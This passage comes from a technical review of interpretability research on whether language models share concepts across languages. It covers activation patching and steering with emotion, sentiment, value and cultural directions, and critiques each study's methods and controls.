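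They also divided the neurons' responses to emotion into a part common to all languages, a part specific to each language, and noise, much like s, c and n in the earlier notation. After correcting for noise, the common part made up 30 to 59% of the emotional response, depending on the model. This is one of the few estimates that separate real differences between languages from sampling error, and it suggests that neither the common nor the language-specific part is negligible.

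However, the language-specific part may reflect the type of recording rather than language or culture. Each language was represented by a single collection of recordings, and some collections used actors while others used spontaneous speech. Zhao and colleagues found that sharing a recording type made languages resemble each other at least as much as being related did. Ries and colleagues' narratives could have the same problem if their Spanish and English passages come from different kinds of website. A second collection of Spanish narratives would show how much the neighbours of *frustrado* change when only the writers change.

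## Experiments that insert averaged or translated word meanings into a model

Researchers can test whether a model can use the average of a word's German, Spanish and Chinese activations by inserting that average into the model as it runs and checking its output. Cosines and probes can't show this. For concrete nouns, the average works at least as well as an activation from a single language. There is less evidence for emotion words, and much of it only concerns whether a text is pleasant or unpleasant.

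### Replacing one activation with another

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, whereas activation patching replaces them. To patch, a researcher runs the model on one text, the source, and saves the activation at a chosen token and layer. They then run the model on a second text, the target, replace the activation at the corresponding place with the saved one, and let the model continue. If the model now writes "book" where it would have written "lemon", the saved activation must have contained information about books in a form the model uses.

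Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to translation in Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five examples of words translated from one language into another, then a new word to translate. In a source prompt, the model might have to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in a target prompt, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

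They first overwrote the activation at the end of the target prompt, one layer at a time. When they patched one of the first dozen layers, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Patching one of the next few layers made it write "lemon" in Italian, and patching a layer from about 16 onwards made it write "book" in Italian. Information about the output language is therefore in place at earlier layers than information about the concept, and a patch can change the language without changing the concept.

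### Averaging a noun over several languages

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations for this. The model might represent concept and language separately, so that the activation for the German word is roughly the sum of a part for "book" and a part for German. Or the two might be entangled, so that the model has separate concepts of "book" for German and French, and needs a different procedure to translate between each pair of languages.

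To decide between these, they averaged the activations for "book" from five source prompts with different pairs of languages. They then put the average in place of the French word for "lemon". If concept and language are separate, averaging keeps the "book" part intact and only blurs the language:

average = book + (1/5) × (German + Dutch + Chinese + Spanish + Russian)

The model should then easily produce the Chinese word for "book". If they are entangled, the average is a mixture that none of the model's translation procedures can handle, and performance should drop.

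The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the averaged activation than with an activation from a single source prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same two languages didn't help in this way, so the improvement didn't come just from using more prompts. Five other models, including the much larger Llama 2 70B, showed the same improvement. The researchers also had the model write a dictionary definition of what the averaged activation represented. These definitions were about as close to published ones as those it wrote when given the word normally, and sometimes closer.

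This is strong evidence that the model can separate a concept from the language expressing it, but weaker evidence that the concept is the same in every language. The two hypotheses leave out a middle case, in which languages share most of a meaning and each adds something of its own. Suppose each language's activation is the sum of a shared part and a language-specific part of length 0.5, and the language-specific parts are unrelated to each other. The German activation is then 0.71 away from the Chinese one, while the average of five languages other than Chinese is only 0.55 away. Averaging would improve translation into Chinese even though the meaning was not exactly the same in any two languages.

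The average in this experiment also included an activation from a prompt that contained the Chinese word for "book". That activation could account for some of the improvement in producing the word.

The concepts were simple nouns for drawable things, such as "lemon", whose meanings presumably differ little between languages. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention the German word *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they did not study.

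### Native speakers examine the errors

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment with 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "poverty". They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points during its training. They excluded both languages of the target prompt from the average. To translate from French into English, for example, they averaged over 42 pairs drawn from Spanish, Mandarin, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. For most language pairs, the patched model translated at least as accurately as the unpatched one, even early in training. This result largely answers the worry about the Chinese word in the earlier study.

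Their control condition helps test whether the shared concept is an English one. Instead of the multilingual average, they inserted an activation from a prompt in which the model merely copied an English word. If the shared space were English, this activation should have worked best in every output language. It did work best at first when the model had to write English, but when the model had to write Russian or Chinese, it did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This counts somewhat against the English-label hypothesis for nouns, although the comparison is uneven because the English activation came from a single English-to-English pair and the average from at least 30 language pairs. The activations for Spanish or Polish words may also have moved towards English during training, as Havaldar and colleagues suspected for emotion words.

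Körner and colleagues then had native speakers label what the patched model wrote. Completely wrong answers, such as "sheep" for "aunt", were less common than near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". When the model was wrong, it gave a more general term more often than a more specific one. Patching did worst on rare words. For translation from French and Spanish, it lowered accuracy on the rarest words.

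The labels showed that patching changed how the model handled words with two senses. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model could translate it as "avocado", and with patching it wrote "attorney", the expected answer. Its translation of Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Körner and colleagues explain that averaging over many languages removes double meanings that only a few of them have and leaves the sense that the languages share. They conclude that some of the apparent gain in translation comes from the model picking a different sense, rather than from it becoming better at translating.

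The avocado sense of *avocat* was absent from the average rather than diluted, because the average excluded French and the words for "lawyer" in the other languages don't have that sense. A list pooled from eight languages including French would retain a trace of it. But the practical result is similar, and the scoring counts it as a success because "attorney" was the answer the researchers wanted.

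### What this predicts for emotion words

If a researcher averaged the activations for Spanish *orgulloso*, French *fier* and other words for "proud", and inserted the average into a model while it translated Mandarin *jiao'ao* ("proud" or "arrogant"), the model would probably write "proud". The researcher would count the translation as accurate even though it had lost the "arrogant" sense.

*Frustración* is a harder case because it differs in meaning from "frustration" but has no separate second sense, and "frustration" is still the nearest English word. A model would write "frustration" whether the inserted activation carried the Spanish meaning, the English meaning or a blend, so the usual scoring can't distinguish them. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same test on a model trained in English and Japanese, counts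 an attempt as successful when the output exactly matches an accepted word for the concept. Having the model write a definition or describe a typical situation would be more informative. If the Spanish activation led to descriptions of people giving up and the English one to descriptions of people losing their temper, researchers could see which kind of description the averaged activation produced.

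Nobody seems to have run this experiment on emotion words. Körner and colleagues studied only nouns and warn that other kinds of word may behave differently. Many emotion words are adjectives and verbs.

Patching emotions also has a difficulty that patching lemons doesn't, because the patch may convey that something emotional is happening but not which emotion it is. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes that convey one of eight emotions without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a small urn. Copying activations from texts with explicit emotion words, such as "devastated" or "furious", into the runs on these scenes made six models better at naming the emotion in the scene, whichever emotion the copied text expressed. A study that patched *frustración* into an English prompt would therefore need to patch in other unpleasant emotions too, and check that they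 had a different effect.

### Steering with a translated list of sentiment words

Laurent and colleagues carried out the largest test so far of a pooled direction for emotional language. Their direction is for sentiment (valence), meaning whether a text is positive or negative, and not for particular emotions. They built it from the English list of rated words and its machine translations into German, Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque, Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. In three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B), they compared the pooled direction with one built from the English words alone.

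The models had to continue 1,000 neutral openings, such as a sentence about someone turning on a computer, in each of the eleven languages. The researchers steered every opening once towards positive and once towards negative text, which gave 2,000 continuations per language. A continuation was a success if it had the intended sentiment and was still in the right language. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, judged the sentiment, and a separate program identified the language. These are the success rates for six of the languages, with the English-only direction first and the pooled direction second:

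| | Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% → 94.3% | 44.5% → 45.1% | 66.4% → 65.8% |
| Chinese | 86.8% → 86.2% | 53.4% → 48.0% | 34.3% → 33.1% |
| Indonesian | 82.3% → 82.0% | 42.9% → 46.8% | 38.6% → 37.0% |
| Basque | 54.7% → 60.7% | 9.2% → 12.2% | 19.6% → 20.4% |
| Hausa | 54.6% → 58.9% | 1.8% → 2.1% | 9.3% → 9.6% |
| Javanese | 37.8% → 37.9% | 10.2% → 9.8% | 4.7% → 4.2% |

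Pooling helped most in languages with a moderate amount of training text. Across Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque combined, the gain was 2.5 percentage points in both Gemma and Qwen and 1.4 in Llama, all statistically significant. For Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese, only Gemma improved significantly, by 2 points. The choice of language mattered far more than the choice of direction.

Many of the failures had little to do with sentiment. In the Javanese test, only about a third of Llama's steered continuations were in Javanese. The steering did work, at least in Gemma. In a smaller test on Hausa, changing the numbers the researchers had selected gave the right sentiment 66% of the time, compared with 17% for changing as many randomly chosen numbers in the same layers.

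In Chinese, Qwen's English direction outperformed the pooled one. The paper concludes that single-language lists remain stronger for languages in which a model has specialised, and Qwen was trained on a great deal of Chinese. But the single-language list was always the English one. The researchers computed and measured a Chinese direction but never steered with it, so the result can't show that Chinese speakers' own idea of "positive" was lost through pooling. The study also doesn't compare the pooled direction with a Basque one in Basque or a Hausa one in Hausa.

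### How much of the gain is due to length

Laurent and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling mainly to the length of the directions. The English direction is long, and directions for languages with little training text are short. Adding a long direction to Javanese activations can push them far outside their normal range, and the model then produces strings of repeated syllables. Averaging over languages gives a shorter direction, which disrupts the model's output less. The best steering strength was 0.5 for the English direction in every model, and 0.75 or 1 for the pooled direction.

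For Hausa in Gemma, the pooled direction had a success rate of 58.9%, compared with 54.6% for the English direction. Shrinking the English direction to the length of the pooled one and using the same strength raised its success rate to 56.1%, or to 56.5% when it was also applied at the places in the model chosen for the pooled direction. Length therefore accounts for less than half of the gain. The rest of the gain was statistically significant for sentiment on its own, but not for the stricter success rate.

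The content of the pooled list probably helped as well, but it's unclear why. The list has many more words, so its direction should be less noisy, and it also contains Hausa words. The researchers could have separated these explanations by leaving Hausa out of the pool or by comparing pooled and English lists of equal size. They did neither, and they acknowledge that they didn't test languages outside the pool.

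### Why the cosines are so high

The cosines between the pooled direction and the single-language directions look like strong evidence for one shared concept. In Gemma, they were 0.98 or higher for every language compared. In Llama, they were above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian, and 0.970 for Javanese. The lowest in any model was 0.937, for Javanese in Qwen. Laurent and colleagues describe this as a "universal" sentiment axis.

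However, these cosines barely reflect the part of the direction that did the steering. The researchers calculated them from the full directions but altered only a small selection of numbers in each layer. In Qwen, the full direction's length peaked at about 1,150, while the length of the selected numbers alone never reached 50. A part's weight in a cosine depends on its squared length, so the selected numbers would contribute only about 0.2% of the total in Qwen, a similar share in Gemma, and about 1% in Llama. Even if these numbers had pointed in opposite directions in two languages, the cosine would have dropped by about 0.02 at most.

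Something other than sentiment, possibly word length, may therefore dominate the full directions. Many language models give the first token of any text a few enormous values, whatever the token is. When a researcher feeds in a bare word and averages over its tokens, a word with more tokens dilutes these values more. If negative words tend to split into more tokens than positive ones, as words with prefixes like "un-" might, the two means would differ in the same few numbers in every language. This would also fit the finding that the length of the direction in Llama and Qwen jumps in an early layer and then hardly changes until the last few. This explanation is only a guess, but comparing positive and negative words with the same number of tokens would test it.

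A high cosine didn't mean steering worked, either. Llama's Javanese direction had a cosine of 0.970 with the pooled one, but steering succeeded in Javanese only about 4% of the time. The paper gives no cosines for Basque, Icelandic or Hausa, the three languages that gained most in Gemma.

### Who decides what counts as positive

The automated judge is a further reason for caution. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 150 English continuations and a native speaker labelled 150 Javanese ones, without seeing the judge's answers. The researcher agreed with 96.7% of the judge's English labels. The native speaker agreed with 78% of its Javanese labels, and with 36 of 50 positive ones. The researchers did no such check for Basque or Hausa.

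Random mistakes by the judge would affect both directions about equally, so they shouldn't create a false advantage for pooling. A shared bias towards English is a bigger problem. The ratings in the word lists come from English, a model translated the neutral openings from English, and the judge may also rely on English ideas of what is favourable. The Javanese speaker used the judge's definition of "positive", which includes being helpful, efficient and comfortable. If a direction made Javanese text sound pleasant by English standards but odd or impolite to people in Java, it would probably still pass this test.

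Laurent and colleagues call the universality of their direction "mathematical rather than cultural" and warn that the method could impose a foreign standard of sentiment on smaller languages. Their results show that a pooled list is useful for a language without labelled data, but not that speakers of the eleven languages share a concept.

### A direction for sorting emotions is not a direction for an emotion

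*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) covers six emotions and uses text written in each language. A model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, and a "function vector" summarises what those examples add. To get one, the researchers averaged the outputs of 20 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while the model read five sentences labelled with emotions. They then added this vector to the model's activations when the prompt contained no examples.

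The vectors improved the model's labeling, and their source language made little difference. Scores have a maximum of 100 and combine the share of the right labels that the model found with the share of its labels that were right. In Qwen3-8B, German sentences scored 16.9 without a vector, 41.9 with a German vector and 44.1 with an English one. English sentences scored 36.4 without a vector, 53.7 with an English one and 54.4 with a Spanish one. Cosine similarities between the vectors from five languages were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in a version of Llama.

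Each language has a single vector for the whole task, and no vector stands for any one emotion, so the results don't show that the five languages share concepts of joy, fear and anger. In a second test, the prompt also listed irrelevant labels such as colours and nationalities. For a sentence about someone whose heart dropped, the model output "yellow" without a vector and "fear" with one. For a sentence about someone pounding on a door and shouting, it output "anger" with a vector. So the vector supplies the instruction to answer with an emotion, and the model infers which emotion from the sentence. Xue and colleagues even chose their 20 attention heads using a simple word-picking task unrelated to emotion.

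The cosines also lack a baseline. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) built function vectors for seven tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its plural. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different tasks had an average cosine of 0.90 when their prompts used the same question format. Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same task gave nearly perpendicular vectors. The cosine of 0.94 between a German and a Spanish vector could therefore come mostly from the shared layout of the prompts.

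Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors depend partly on the language and format of the prompts used to build them. When the task was to give the opposite of "salty" in English, a vector built from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One built from French examples mainly promoted the beginnings of French words, and one built from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. They then built "concept vectors" from different attention heads, chosen because their outputs were similar for the same task across formats and languages. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in all three cases. Concept vectors usually had a weaker but more consistent steering effect than function vectors. Choosing attention heads in a similar way might help to find emotion directions that don't depend on the wording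 of the prompt.

Another result from Xue and colleagues may be better evidence of differences between languages. When the model had full examples in its prompt and no vector, the language of the examples often affected scores a great deal. German sentences scored 64.1 with German examples and 45.2 with English ones. Full examples show which sentences people labelled as fear or anger, and the vector seems to lose much of that information. The gap in the German scores could reflect differences in how German and English annotators use the labels, or differences in topic or style between the two datasets. Examples in the same language weren't always better. Russian sentences, for example, scored higher with Spanish examples than with Russian ones.

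### Vectors from native speakers' associations

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, came closer to a direction for each emotion in each language. They used large databases of the words that English and Chinese speakers associate with other words. For each of 26 emotions, they selected up to ten associated words in each language and found which of the model's internal features those words activated. They then used the most distinctive features to make a separate steering vector for each emotion in each language. Gemma-2-9B had praised a painting as deeply moving, but called it an insult when steered with the English "anger" vector.

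The features that English and Chinese emotion words had in common predicted people's ratings of valence and arousal about as well as the model's full set of features. But a regression trained on one language's ratings predicted that language's ratings more accurately than the other's. These results fit the view that a large part of how the model represents emotion words is shared between the languages and a smaller part is specific to each.

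Wu and colleagues started from the words that speakers associate with each emotion word, which avoids translating an English list. But they kept only the associated words whose features inside the model were most similar to those of the emotion word, and this may have removed some of the cultural differences. If Chinese speakers link pride with a word that the model doesn't, this step would have removed it.

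Wu and colleagues used each vector only in its own language. Reichman and colleagues steered emotions across languages and report the strongest control for basic emotions, where translation is least likely to cause problems. A more revealing experiment would steer Chinese text with the English vector for pride and then with the Chinese one, and ask Chinese readers who don't know which vector was used to describe what the writer feels.

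## Steering values across languages

Several groups have run part of such an experiment for values. They build a direction in one language or culture, use it to steer a model in another, and mostly judge the result with questionnaires or other models instead of human readers. They also tend to start from dilemmas or whole answers instead of single words. A choice between two actions can show whose freedom is meant and what someone would give up for it, which the word "freedom" alone doesn't. Dilemmas are therefore attractive for thick terms, but whoever writes them can decide what the value means.

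### Twelve Chinese values in six languages

Most studies start from English and go to other languages. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that compared seven value concepts in 2024) starts from Chinese. Four of its twelve values concern the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four concern society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four concern the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). The paper describes them as rooted in Chinese culture. They are also the "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012, so they are an official list, not a record of how Chinese speakers use these words.

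The researchers took topics from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 write dilemmas about them. Each dilemma has two options, one that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it for something else. Two graduate students checked 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. Versions in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, each proofread by a student of that language, brought the total to 86,400.

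They built a direction for each value by difference in means, contrasting the options that upheld it with the conflicting ones, and steered in the half of the layers where the two means were furthest apart. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, know Chinese well, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned mostly from English. Each model rated how much the option upholding the value resembled its own choice, from 0 to 4. These are the average ratings in four of the languages, apparently rescaled to 100, with the gain from steering in brackets:

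| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Before steering, Mistral's support was 28 points lower when the question was in Chinese than in Russian, while the Qwen models varied much less across languages. Llama's support was notably weak in Arabic. Mistral and Llama probably understand some of these languages poorly, which could explain the low ratings at least as well as a difference in values. The differences between languages also depend on how support is measured. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two options, its average support for the twelve values was between 61.7% and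 62.7% in all four languages.

One dilemma shows how hard the ratings are to interpret. The governor of a mountain county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but could damage wildlife habitats. The "freedom" option is to allow them, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose how they develop. Mistral rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its stated reason in Chinese was that wildlife mattered more, so the 0 reflects a view about conservation as much as one about freedom. Many English speakers would also hesitate to call this freedom, because it belongs to the county government rather than its residents.

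Steering raised the ratings in all sixteen combinations of model and language, by 5.9 points on average. The large Russian gain for Llama needs checking, because a rival method's reported gain in the same test would take the score to 106. In a separate transfer test, Xu and colleagues applied directions computed from the Chinese dilemmas to five other languages, including French and Vietnamese, for which they prepared versions of the dilemmas. Ratings rose in all five, and they conclude that representations of values are partly shared across languages.

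A less interesting explanation is that these directions largely separate good conduct from bad. Most of the motives that conflict with the values are vices: bribery and nepotism oppose justice, "racial superiority" opposes equality, and "laziness in governance" opposes dedication. Only a few are legitimate values themselves, such as innovation, which is set against the rule of law. A direction built from such contrasts should work in any language where the model can tell corruption from honesty. The models also rated only the option that upheld the value, so a direction that made them more agreeable would have raised the scores too.

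On a set of Chinese safety questions outside the dataset, steering made the models' answers less harmful. One model had listed ways for illegal businesses to avoid inspections, but refused after being steered towards the rule of law. These results don't settle whether the directions carry culture-specific meanings, because steering towards almost any good behaviour might have had the same effect. Steering towards friendliness and measuring support for the rule of law would be more informative.

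Even a direction specific to one value can carry an unfamiliar meaning into another language. The dataset defines democracy as public participation in governance, collective decision-making and involvement in social affairs, without mentioning elections. If the Chinese direction made an English answer favour consulting residents, that answer would count as more democratic in the experiment. English speakers might approve of the consultation but not call it democracy unless residents could vote the officials out.

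### Schwartz's values from English to Korean

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built directions for Schwartz's ten values in English. They had models answer about 26,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers built each direction from the contrast between the two groups. They then used the directions to steer Qwen2.5-7B while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire of short portraits.

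The rating for the intended value rose by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean. Han, Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture "language-agnostic value semantics". But the English directions raised the rating more in Spanish than in English, and Spanish speakers can hardly share the English concept more fully than English speakers do. The size of a gain must therefore depend on other things, such as the starting rating.

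Their evidence about structure is stronger. They built a second direction for each value from answers written under an instruction to prioritise it. What the two versions shared partly reproduced Schwartz's circle and fit the four broad groups of values fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect). A direction for general goodness wouldn't arrange ten values in this way. However, the circle came from English answers that a model had labelled. Directions built from Korean answers, with Korean speakers deciding which ones expressed tradition, might form a different circle.

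Successful steering also doesn't guarantee that values keep the right relationships to one another. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared two families of steering methods that were about equally accurate at producing the intended value. One family preserved the relationships that Schwartz's theory predicts, while the other lost them and shifted related values unpredictably.

### Can neutral wording make a direction independent of country?

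In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to avoid choosing a culture by using the two axes of the long-running World Values Survey. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, obedience, abortion, national pride and authority. The second runs from survival to self-expression and covers security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust.

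Dang and colleagues used Gemini, a Google model, to turn the survey questions into dilemmas in English about family, work and law. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a dilemma in which a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers kept 600 dilemmas, built the directions from half of them and tested on the rest. They call the directions "country-agnostic" because the dilemmas are neutrally worded and name no country.

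They then tried to move three small models to the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam in the survey data. The table gives each model's distance from each country's position without intervention, with a detailed prompt describing a typical citizen, and with both the prompt and steering.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.08 → 2.03 → 0.48 | 1.71 → 1.68 → 1.30 | 2.14 → 1.19 → 1.63 |
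| India | 3.59 → 2.40 → 0.63 | 2.45 → 2.20 → 1.86 | 3.66 → 2.55 → 0.75 |
| Mexico | 3.81 → 3.48 → 0.59 | 2.65 → 2.76 → 2.05 | 3.90 → 3.02 → 1.60 |
| Vietnam | 2.97 → 2.87 → 0.30 | 1.80 → 1.53 → 1.14 | 3.05 → 1.18 → 1.67 |

Adding the direction helped in ten of twelve cases, and Qwen's answers came very close to Vietnam's survey position. But the method used a lot of information about each country. The prompt described the country's average survey answers in words, and the researchers chose the steering strength for each country that brought the model closest to the survey position on a separate set of dilemmas. The results show that the directions are useful controls, but they don't show that the directions mean the same thing in all four countries. The prompts may also contain an error. They describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although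 surveys usually find both countries among the happier ones, so someone may have read the scale backwards.

A model fills in a setting even when a text names no country, so such a text isn't neutral. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B creative writing prompts that mentioned no country. Of the 22 countries compared, the model's internal features placed 33% of the answers closest to the United States and 27% closest to the United Kingdom. A model probably also fills in an American or British office when given a dilemma about "your company" and its holidays.

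People also disagree about what is neutral. Two human raters, one Indian and one Vietnamese, checked whether either option in each of the 300 test dilemmas seemed morally preferable. One marked 15 dilemmas as not neutral, the other marked none, and Claude marked 25. Many of the dilemmas marked as not neutral were about religion, which is a problem for testing an axis that runs from traditional to secular.

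Sixty-five Vietnamese people then answered both the survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas. For six of the ten questions, their survey answers were significantly correlated with their choices. The correlation for trust was −0.30, while the other five were positive, so trusting people may have chosen the wary option more often. National pride was one of the four questions with no significant relationship. According to Dang and colleagues, its dilemmas contrast nationalism with cosmopolitanism, which isn't quite what the survey asks about. There was no similar check in Denmark, India or Mexico.

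Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, by 72 to 81% as much. The researchers point out that the axes are correlated in the survey as well, at 0.47 across countries. If both axes have a similar spread, that correlation would predict a side effect of about 47%, so the axes seem to be more tightly linked in the models than in the survey. A correlation across countries also needn't hold for each country. When steered towards Denmark, Gemma moved away from the Danish position on the survival axis in all three kinds of dilemma.

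Neutral wording can therefore remove an explicit cue, but it can't remove the influence of country, because the choice of survey questions, the settings of the dilemmas and the model's defaults all still reflect particular cultures. The dilemmas were also all in English, so the study doesn't show whether the directions would work in Vietnamese or Danish.

### Reading a country from activations

Khanuja and colleagues also measured how much cultural information a model's activations contain. They collected 4,334 short statements about customs, food and daily life in 22 countries, about half of them written by GPT-4.1, and removed the names of countries and nationalities. They then trained a linear probe to predict the country from the activations, and scored it with the same kind of combined measure that Xue and colleagues used for emotion labels. The probe scored 53.2% at its best layer and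 above 30% at every layer, compared with 4.5% for random guessing.

A perfect score was impossible, because some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit many countries, and the labels included England and Scotland as well as the United Kingdom. The mistakes were often between neighbouring or culturally related countries. So the model clearly distinguishes countries, and a direction built from examples set in one country could easily contain some of that country's character.

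However, the probe mostly detects knowledge *about* a country. A model can recognise Canada from maple syrup without knowing what Canadians mean by fairness. The internal features that distinguished France and Italy were about food and national culture, while those for Russia were largely about sanctions and international relations, which is probably not how Russians would describe their own culture. The statements were in English, and a model can learn a great deal about a country from what outsiders write.

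In 48% of comparisons, steering with directions built from these features made stories more faithful to the target culture than naming the country in the prompt did, and in 24% it made them less faithful. Two language models judged the stories, and their judgments may reflect the outsiders' view.

### Towards English and towards local culture

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model has the local knowledge but doesn't use it unless the question mentions the country.

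They built a direction to close this gap by comparing activations with and without a phrase such as "I live in Turkey". Directions made from English prompts also worked in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They then averaged the directions for several cultures and applied the average to a culture they had left out. For Turkey, the average raised the share of local answers from 56% to 68%, and the Turkish direction raised it to 70%. For Bangladesh, the average raised the share from 62% to 68%, and the Bangladeshi direction raised it to 78%.

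The average probably acts as an instruction to answer as a local would. If so, a pooled direction can work in every culture without containing any belief or custom that the cultures share. Veselovsky and colleagues worried that the average might only mean "not American", since one of the two possible answers was always American. That seems unlikely, because the average also raised the share of American answers to English questions from 60% to 66%, and it helped when the options came from several cultures.

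Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, used the same kind of local direction to study a conflict in training multilingual models. Some answers, such as how much of the body is water, should be the same in every language, while others, such as the emergency phone number, should change. Training a model to represent different languages more similarly improves the first kind of answer but worsens the second, a harm they call "cultural erasure". In Gemma 3 12B, one such method raised scores on general exam questions by 1.9 percentage points but lowered scores on questions about everyday local life by 3.4 points.

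The study compared two directions at each of the model's 48 layers. The English direction is the average difference between English questions and their translations. The local direction is the difference between questions that name a country and the same questions without the country name. The two directions lie close to the same line in the shallower layers and approach a right angle in deeper ones, coming closest at layer 28. The measure doesn't distinguish opposite directions from identical ones, so the overlap in the shallower layers may partly mean that moving towards English moves the model away from local answers.

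A right angle is weak evidence on its own, because unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The steering results are more convincing. In the original model, adding the local direction at layer 20 raised accuracy on local questions from 47.6% to only 48.7%. Adding it at layer 28 instead raised accuracy on local questions to 55.3%, and accuracy on general questions rose slightly, from 58.9% to 59.2%. Also adding the English direction at layer 20 gave 55.4% on local questions and 59.4% on general ones. Steering in the deeper layers can therefore strengthen local knowledge without disturbing shared knowledge.

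The separation is only partial. Steering raised accuracy on local questions by 12.7 points in Korean but by only 2.4 in Arabic, for which the local answers came from Algeria. Models with stronger alignment training also responded less to steering, and Han, Agrawal and Briakou conclude that these models had permanently lost some cultural knowledge.

The shared and culture-specific parts of a value may not split the same way as those of a fact. An emergency number is a fact with a known answer in each country, but the local part of "honour" belongs to the meaning of the word. A question that names Algeria might change which facts the model gives without changing the meaning of honour it uses. The English direction mostly captures the difference between English text and other text, which isn't the same as English culture.

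### What successful transfer proves

Directions for many things transfer between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, directions from other languages increased the use of metaphor, irony and similar devices in 23 of 24 model-language averages, and the overall rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The directions made the models write more figuratively, but the figures of speech still differed by language. A direction for honour could likewise make a model talk more about honour in both Arabic and English without changing what honour means in each language.

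Transfer experiments also need to show that a direction taken from another language works better than an arbitrary one. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) includes this control for directions that represent languages. On maths problems in twelve languages, average accuracy was 65.9% with a direction for the problem's own language, 63.6% with one for the most similar language, 62.4% with a random direction of the same length, and 62.1% with one for the least similar language. Without the random direction, the result for the least similar language might have looked like weak transfer. Experiments on values should also test directions for other values, to rule out a general push towards good behaviour or agreement.

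With those controls, successful transfer shows that applying a direction in another language causes the effect the scorer was looking for. But speakers of that language might not recognise the value. Suppose a Chinese freedom direction made Spanish answers more favourable to the independence of local governments. A scorer using the Chinese definition would record a success, while Spanish readers who didn't know the aim might say that the writer cared about *autonomía* (autonomy) and never mention *libertad* (freedom).

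Veselovsky and colleagues recommend studies with people from the relevant cultures. The blind comparison proposed earlier for pride would also work for values, ideally with unsteered texts as a control. If readers named the same value in texts steered with a borrowed direction and in texts steered with one built by native speakers, that would be good evidence that the value had transferred along with the effect.

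## Whether translated word lists and test sets measure the same thing

Few steering studies ask native speakers what a steered text expresses, partly because translated materials are much easier to get. A researcher can download a word list in a hundred languages, have one model translate the test sentences and have another judge the results. Most of the judgements about the Hausa or Javanese words then come from English speakers or models.

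### Where the scores in a translated list come from

Laurent and colleagues built their sentiment direction from Saif Mohammad's NRC-VAD lexicon, which scores English words for valence, arousal and dominance. In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) reports that about eight people rated each of the newest entries on a seven-point scale, choosing the answer they thought most English speakers would agree with. About 95% of the raters lived in the United States. When Mohammad split the ratings into random halves, the valence scores from the two halves correlated at 0.99.

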